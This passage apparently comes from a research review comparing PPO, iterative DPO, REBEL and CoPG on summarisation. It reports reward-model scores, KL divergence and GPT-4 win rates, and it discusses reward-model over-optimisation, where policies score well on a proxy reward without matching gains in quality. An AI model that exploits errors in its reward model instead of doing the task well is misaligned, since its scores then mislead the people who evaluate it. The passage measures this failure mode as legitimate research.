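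Neither study tested REBEL or CoPG, but the TL;DR results provide some evidence on the role of the objective. At both model sizes, PPO and iterative DPO reached almost the same reward-model score at almost the same KL divergence, but PPO's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, was more than 4 points higher at both sizes, a difference of about four standard errors. Policies with the same reward-model score can therefore differ in quality, depending on how they were trained. At 2.8 billion parameters, DPO on stored preferences scored slightly higher than PPO on the reward model, but its KL divergence was more than twice as large and its win rate was 13.7 points lower.

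REBEL shows no over-optimisation in these summarisation results. Across the four values of β, a higher reward-model score always came with a higher win rate, up to a KL divergence of 29. The experiment did not test higher divergences, so it does not show when the win rate would stop rising with the score. Flet-Berliac and colleagues acknowledge that the KL penalty is CoPG's only protection in regions where the reward model is wrong.
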